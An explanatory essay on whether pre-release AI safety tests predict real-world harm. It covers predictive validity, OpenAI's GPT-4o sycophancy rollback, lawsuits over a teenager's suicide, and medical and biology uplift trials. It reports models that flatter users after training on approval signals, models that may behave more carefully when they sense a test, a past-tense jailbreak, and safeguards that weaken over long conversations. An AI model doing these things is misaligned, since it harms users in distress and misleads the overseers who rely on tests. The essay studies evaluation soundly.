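# Does testing AI models before release predict the harm they do afterwards?

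## What it would mean for a release test to predict harm

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff test it, and sometimes a government institute or an outside firm does too. Testers try to find out whether the model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether users can talk it into doing things it would normally refuse, and whether it deceives or flatters people. A pre-deployment test is any such evaluation done before the company releases the model to the public or starts using it internally. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that also describes its safeguards.

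The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on release tests. It also says that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Lawmakers have started to use test results too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

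A developer that releases a model on the strength of its tests is in effect predicting that the model will not behave much worse in users' hands than it did in testing. Anyone with the right data could check that prediction after release, but few have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the link between evaluation results and real-world harm among the field's unsolved problems.

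### Predictive validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with aptitude tests, and their terms fit AI well enough to borrow. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the basic procedure. An investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two. She is studying predictive validity if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. Concurrent validity matters mainly when one test is meant to replace another. In the paper's example, an employer may care a good deal about something that a块 block test score predicts, even though he does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks.

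For AI models, predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the kind of outcome the test concerns. The outcome may be a behaviour, a misuse or a harm, as long as someone observes it after release.

Suppose a developer writes 500 health questions, has a model answer them, and asks doctors to mark each answer safe or unsafe. The doctors mark 2% unsafe. The test has content validity if the 500 questions are a fair sample of what people ask a chatbot about their health. It has construct validity if the score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case medical judgement. The 2% may not measure that, because a model that told everyone to see a doctor would score better without using any judgement. The test has predictive validity if models that give more unsafe answers in the test also give more unsafe advice in use. To check this, doctors mark a sample of real health conversations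 after release by the same rules. Each model supplies only one pair of scores and outcomes, so a developer with four releases has four pairs to compare, while an employer testing 300 recruits has 300.

A test can have one of these properties without the others. The block test looks nothing like most jobs but may still predict performance in them. A set of real patients' questions may predict poorly if the model behaves differently when tested than in ordinary work. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that more ambitious claims need stronger evidence. If a system solves Mathematical Olympiad problems, they consider it fairly reasonable to infer that it can do textbook linear algebra, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons like a human expert. The claim that a model is safe enough for a hundred million users is also ambitious, so it needs the stronger kind of evidence.

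Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a criterion may be no better than the test it is used to check. In their example, a test for "compulsive rigidity" is compared with psychiatrists' ratings, and they conclude that the ratings should not be treated as more authoritative than the test. A count of reported AI incidents has a similar weakness, since it depends on who notices a problem and who reports it. Nobody wants to wait for the worst outcomes, such as an attack with mass casualties, to find out whether a test predicts them, so testers have to rely on indirect arguments about what their scores measure.

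### What each kind of test forecasts

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (displaying it). Elicitation means trying to close the gap between them with better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. A capability test supports a conditional forecast that if people set out to use the model for a given purpose, they will get about this far and not much further. The forecast doesn't estimate how many people will try, and it is wrong if even one person gets much further.

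Testers often cannot run the task they are worried about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with AI help. Testers cannot observe that directly, so they may have to use a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen as a proxy.

A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold against people who try to get round them, and developers use the result to forecast how much effort that will take after release. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. If a dozen specialists spend two weeks without finding a universal jailbreak, the developer infers that outsiders will need longer, but there may be thousands of outsiders, and they have no deadline. Researchers often classify safeguard tests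 as capability tests, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) does, but separating them is useful because a tester can measure a model's ability correctly and still be wrong about whether the public can use it.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do without anyone pushing it, such as whether it flatters, deceives or exceeds its instructions. The forecast is a rate, so sample size matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that, given a harm rate, a sample size and a standard of evidence, one can compute what an evaluation establishes. In the simplest case, if a model misbehaves in a share *p* of conversations, and testers draw *n* prompts independently from the same kind of conversation, the chance that they see no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 520 prompts and a true rate of 1%, that chance is about 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a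 rate that high. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95%, so a clean result is almost no evidence against that rate. Testers would need about 30,000 clean prompts to exclude it with 95% confidence. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce a thousand failures a month on a service that handles ten million such conversations in that time.

### From a score to a harm

Three steps separate a test score from a harm. The score has to reflect a real ability or tendency, that ability or tendency has to appear when people use the model, and that use has to hurt someone.

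In the health example, the model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the test questions, but it may have recognised them as a test and answered more carefully than usual. Without that extra care, the rate on the same questions might be 4%. It could then rise to 8% in real use, where people leave out important symptoms or insist on a diagnosis they have already settled on. Yet most people who get unsafe advice may ignore it or see a doctor anyway. A developer who expected injuries in proportion to the 2% could therefore forecast too much harm, even though the real rate of unsafe answers was four times the test rate. Errors at different steps can cancel, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that each step was sound.

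Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, put rough figures on a chain of this kind. Only the first figure comes from a test: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of the copyright-related requests in a jailbreak benchmark. They multiply that by the share of real queries that look like jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). This gives an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year. They offer it as an illustration, not a prediction, and some of the inputs are loose proxies.

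The same researchers also built a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In its scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because an estimated 59% of the teenage users were on OpenAI's platform and 3% on Anthropic's. These are estimates of exposure, not observed injuries. They suggest that two models with the same failure rate can differ greatly in the harm they do, and refining the test questions would not reveal that difference.

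### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests tend to overstate usefulness. One study they cite found that an AI agent's working code still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it. Another found that AI help slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. For risk, the worry is that a model looks harmless in testing and then does damage. But tests could also overstate risk, because a criminal who struggled with a model as those programmers did would cause less harm than its scores suggest.

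The report gives three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure; a multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, models that score well do not reliably behave well in use. Third, test designers cannot foresee every way a model will fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, got past models' refusals just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives similar reasons. Test suites are too narrow, testers pick prompts likely to cause trouble, and models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most assessments test one model in isolation and that few involve representative numbers of human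 participants.

Bengio and colleagues describe two studies in support of the claim that scores do not carry over, but both are weaker evidence than their report suggests. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer and then asked them questions about general facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The report's figure of 10 to 30 points follows the paper's abstract. The warm versions' scores on benchmarks of broad knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, except that one small model scored lower on knowledge.

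The report infers from this that some harms surface only during deployment. But Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors in a laboratory, using existing question sets. One group of tests missed a fault that another group caught, and a developer could fix that gap in coverage before release by running more tests.

The other study, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025), is medical. According to the report, models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Hippocratic AI, which Bhimani co-founded, ran a safety-validation exercise in which 6,234 American clinicians evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's own healthcare agent over four versions. The main result was that the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%. This looks more like a very large test with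 repairs along the way than a record of what happened to patients after release.

The past-tense trick was also a laboratory finding, so none of the three studies compares a score from before release with an outcome after it. There are good reasons to expect a gap between the two, but these studies do not measure its size.

Yu and colleagues reviewed the design of 210 published safety benchmarks, and they describe their counts as indicative. Of the benchmarks, 81% cover only risks that researchers already know about, and only two were designed to find wholly unforeseen behaviour. About 79% mainly report a pass-or-fail proportion. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In 68%, the tests are single exchanges with no follow-up from the user. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation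 or a social standard.

The reviewers describe the resulting scores as proxies of proxies. A designer turns an idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts, then turns the model's answers into a number. Halving that number may not halve people's exposure to harm. The review shows that most published benchmarks lack information that a forecast of harm would need, especially about severity. Because it examines only the benchmarks' designs, it cannot show that forecasts based on them fail. It also does not cover the private tests that developers run.

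### Whether forecasting is the right standard

Many people who build these tests would say they never claimed to forecast harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends reading results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

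Other tests are meant to find faults so that engineers can repair them. If testers discover a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before it causes harm, the test has succeeded, and it would be wrong to count it as a failed forecast. Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction between stress-testing a model in rare situations and estimating how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

The objection is right about what many tests are for, and it rules out some crude comparisons. A failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty does not estimate anything in everyday traffic. But the objection does not cover what developers do with the results. A lower bound shows that the model is at least this capable. To release it, developers also have to believe that it is not much more capable, or that the safeguards will be enough if it is. A safety margin is a guess at how far the model's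 capability exceeds its test results. The natural evidence for the size of that margin is how far earlier models exceeded their test results once people had them, which is again a question of predictive validity.

Researchers also disagree about how reassuring a poor score is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. On the lower-bound view, a poor score is less reassuring because better elicitation might raise it. The two positions are compatible if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the testers tried hard enough. Whether they did often becomes clear only after release, when many more people, with more time and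 better tools, have worked on the same model.

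## GPT-4o, flattery and users in distress

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The update had gone through OpenAI's release checks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem, describes those checks and most of their results, so outsiders can compare them with what happened after release.

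### How the update passed

OpenAI reported making five major updates to GPT-4o after launching it in May 2024. For each one, it fine-tuned a model on examples of good answers and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

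The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data favoured agreeable answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict which button users would press, and that this reward was easier to increase than the others.

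The updated model then went through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI does not give the update's safety scores, but evidently they did not stop the release. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, in sessions informally called "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

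So OpenAI had to choose between its metrics and the impressions of a few testers. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and user feedback. Late that night staff changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the behaviour, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

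### Why the numbers looked good

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company knew about the risk. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for a while. Lambert also points to established research on sycophancy. OpenAI therefore released the model based on forecasts about other things, and made no forecast about flattery that could turn out wrong.

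The A/B test predicted only whether people would like the new version, and it may have been right about that. However, the new reward signal had also trained the model to win approval. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a comparison that counts them, whether its answers have become better or only more pleasing. Cronbach and Meehl's procedure requires an independent measure of what the investigator wants to predict, but OpenAI used much the same measure to train the model and to check it.

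Users also give their approval right away. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a rash plan is brilliant and regret following it a month later, but the feedback they gave at the time won't reflect that regret.

The expert testers' misgivings about the update were a better guide than the quantitative results, but those misgivings were vague. The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar misgivings about an update that went on to cause no trouble, so this one success is weak evidence that such impressions forecast well. The company's two accounts also give no rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update, so even the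 conclusion that sycophancy increased rests on judgement rather than measurement.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### A perfect score on self-harm

The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days, and the most serious allegation against the model concerns an earlier period. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that introduced that version. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his months of conversations with the ordinary version, so rolling back the update could not have fixed whatever went wrong in them.

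OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the highest possible score, 1.0, on the self-harm test in both text and speech, meaning that graders found no unsafe answers, or too few to change the rounded score. The card lists this category as self-harm instructions, so the test seems to have measured whether the model would supply methods rather than whether it would notice that a person was getting worse.

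The card does not say whether each test was a single exchange, but a later document suggests that most were. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces a harder set of tests and says that, unlike the company's standard set, they use long conversations with many messages on each side. The self-harm test for GPT-4o probably belonged to that standard set or an earlier version of it.

OpenAI did examine longer conversations through red-teaming. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers tried to make GPT-4o misbehave. They covered self-harm among other subjects, and three of the four phases included conversations of several turns. Such red-teaming finds faults but doesn't measure how common they are, and the GPT-4o card gives no self-harm rate for long conversations. It also reports that some early users talked to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. One told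 it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but said the effects over longer periods needed study.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in a long exchange it might give an answer that breaks the safeguards. OpenAI also said its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

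A test made of single exchanges cannot detect that kind of decline, no matter how many exchanges it includes. Thirty thousand opening messages answered without a failure would show that a model rarely fails at the start of a conversation, but not how often it fails two hundred messages later.

The Raines' lawyers say in their complaint that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm tests with a single prompt and 73.5% on tests with many turns, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Both figures come from the GPT-5 card. The gap probably overstates the effect of length alone, because OpenAI designed the newer, multi-turn tests to be more challenging, according to the card.

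### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

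The shares are tiny, but they represent many people. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). On those totals, 0.15% is between 750,000 and 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Because the conversations are so rare, a detector sensitive enough to catch a useful share of them will also flag many harmless ones. The figures also count people in distress who use ChatGPT, not people it harms. Estimating harm would first require knowing how often the model answers these people badly. OpenAI reported that bad answers became 65% to 80% less common, but not how common they had been.

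### What the lawsuits allege about testing

Several plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o. The Raines allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, brought the launch forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Florida, the first state to sue, also alleges a one-week evaluation. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state adds that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

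The Raines also allege that OpenAI evaluated the model's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

Haste alone probably doesn't explain why testing missed the self-harm risk. GPT-4o already had a perfect score on the self-harm test, and another month of the same test would presumably have produced the same score. The preparedness evaluations in the GPT-4o card covered cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so rushing them would not explain a miss on self-harm. The allegation that the tests were badly designed because they used one-off prompts fits the published record better, although it leaves out the red-teamers' longer conversations.

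The Raines also allege a failure that release tests don't measure. In the passages that Hendrix quotes, they say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If that is right, the company's systems detected the danger during the conversations, and part of the failure was in how the company responded to the flags.

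On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). These are consumer-protection suits, so what OpenAI told the public about its testing matters as well as what the tests found.

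*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. Fortune notes that the allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

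In a court filing in the Raine case, OpenAI argues that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to the filing, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

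Neither point settles whether the chatbot caused harm. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still do damage with a later reply, a pattern OpenAI itself described in August 2025. A harmful reply in the logs is not proof either, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. People already in danger may turn to ChatGPT more than others do, in which case heavy use and suicide would be correlated even if the conversations made no difference or helped a little. And so many users show signs of suicidal intent every week that some will die however the model responds.

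To show an effect, researchers would have to compare deaths or hospital admissions among similar people who used different versions of the model, or none. The lawsuits cannot provide that comparison because they start from people who came to harm. They can uncover full chat logs and internal test records, which would at least show how the model responded and what OpenAI knew.

### Newer tests beside live results

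OpenAI has since added tests for most of these faults, and for some it has also published a measurement from production traffic, meaning real conversations with a released model. It started with sycophancy. On a fixed set of prompts in the GPT-5 card, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

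The test and live figures agree closely on a fault for which OpenAI had no release test a few months earlier. But this is only one comparison, and OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary. The company had also used a sycophancy score as one of the rewards in training GPT-5. If the training, the test and the live measurement all used the same grading method, all three would have missed any kind of flattery that the method could not detect.

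In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies such as delusions, psychosis and mania. It ran them on the GPT-5 chat model it had released in August. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 27% of that model's answers on mental health were acceptable, and 51% of those on emotional reliance. An updated version, released on 3 October, scored 93% and 98%.

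The August scores look alarming partly by design, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This also makes the improvement look larger than it is. A developer who picks questions because one model failed them can expect the next model to do somewhat better on them, even if it is no better in general. The estimates that OpenAI published for live traffic allow a rough check:

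| Subject | Failures in the test, August to October version | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change in all three subjects but overstated the improvement in two. The self-harm figure from live use also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. The standard for a bad answer is loose, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

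The two GPT-5.1 models released in November were a harder trial for pre-release testing because they differed only slightly from their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both test results and early A/B measurements from live use. On mental health, the Thinking model improved in both, while the Instant model got slightly worse in the test and slightly better in live use. On emotional reliance, the Instant model got worse in both, while the Thinking model got slightly worse in the test but better in live use.

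The two measures agreed on direction in two of the four comparisons, the number expected by chance. Three of the live results had low statistical confidence and could easily be noise. The fourth, on the Thinking model and emotional reliance, had high confidence and went in the opposite direction from the test result.

Both measurements could be correct. The tests consist mostly of very long conversations into which OpenAI has inserted bad replies from earlier models, to see whether the new model continues the same way. The A/B figures come from ordinary use. A model could improve in ordinary conversations while getting worse in extreme ones. If the most serious harm comes from extreme conversations, as the lawsuits allege, a falling average would offer little reassurance. The tests might then be a better guide than the A/B figures for a developer trying to prevent deaths, but checking that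 would require data on what happened to people after those conversations.

In the long scripted conversations, testers write everything in advance and grade only the model's next answer, so they cannot see how the conversation would have gone if the model had been answering from the start. For GPT-5.3 Instant, in 2026, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model's actual answers. These tests come closer to reproducing the gradual decline that the company had described in August 2025. OpenAI released the model even though it scored slightly lower on self-harm than its predecessor, 0.911 against 0.920, and, as VentureBeat reported, also did worse on the standard self-harm test.

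A test that simulates a conversation still covers only one, while Adam Raine talked with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT short safety summaries that carry signs of risk over from earlier chats. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, the summaries improved the safety of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

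## Benchmarks against trials with people, in health advice and laboratory biology

Randomised trials can provide the comparison that the lawsuits over ChatGPT lack. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and count how many succeed in each group. If they also test the model alone, they can see how much of its ability people gain by using it.

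Researchers have run trials with people in health advice and laboratory biology, where models had already matched or beaten experts on written questions. The trials test whether an ability that a model shows in testing also appears when ordinary people use the model. This is the step before harm, which the trials do not measure.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial to test whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help people judge what might be wrong with them and what to do about it. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, but the data come from August to October 2024.

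Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home. In one, a young man gets a severe headache on a night out. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

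The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

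### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations to see how often each chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition to its user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
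| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The chatbots scored about 26 percentage points lower in conversation with users than when given the full scenario, often because users left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that in 16 the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more later. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

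Scores fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. An exam question does not test interviewing skill, because its writer has already picked out the important facts.

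### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

To see whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers took 236 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, that matched the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across scenarios, the models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results.

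Bean and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which a second model played the patient. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both more often than real people did. Their choices were also far too uniform. For most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their results weakly predicted the scenarios in which real users would choose the right action, but did not predict those in which real users would name a relevant condition.

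This is a reason for caution about the tests with simulated users that OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.3 Instant. A simulated user may describe its situation more clearly than a person would, and then follow more of the advice. OpenAI's simulations may be more lifelike than a 2024 model told to act as a patient, but checking that requires comparing them with real conversations.

The trial provides less evidence about whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because it included only three models. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when tested alone and most often in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation were about six percentage points either way, so the reversal may be due to chance.

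The participants were also not ill. They received £2.25 each and had nothing at stake in getting the answer right. A real patient might be more careful, or might panic. Newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Medical training does not remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI did better alone than medical professionals did with its help. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, argues that medical chatbots need testing with real users, much as new drugs need clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026).

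### Expert scores in biology

Developers test models on biology because they fear that one could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. For several years, models scored below human experts, which developers could cite as evidence that this was unlikely. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology test with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

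Luca Righetti, cited earlier for his view that high scores don't necessarily mean danger, helped run a trial testing whether novices could use a model's knowledge in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training.

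The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. All of them first had four hours of training in using AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some requests about biology, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what the public could get from them. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model.

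The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

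Most experts had expected more participants to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without a model and 27% with one. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

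The trial contradicts the forecast success rate much more firmly than the forecast benefit of using models. If 27% of the 77 people with models had finished, that would have been about 21 people, but only four did. The forecast also implied that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher success rates. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

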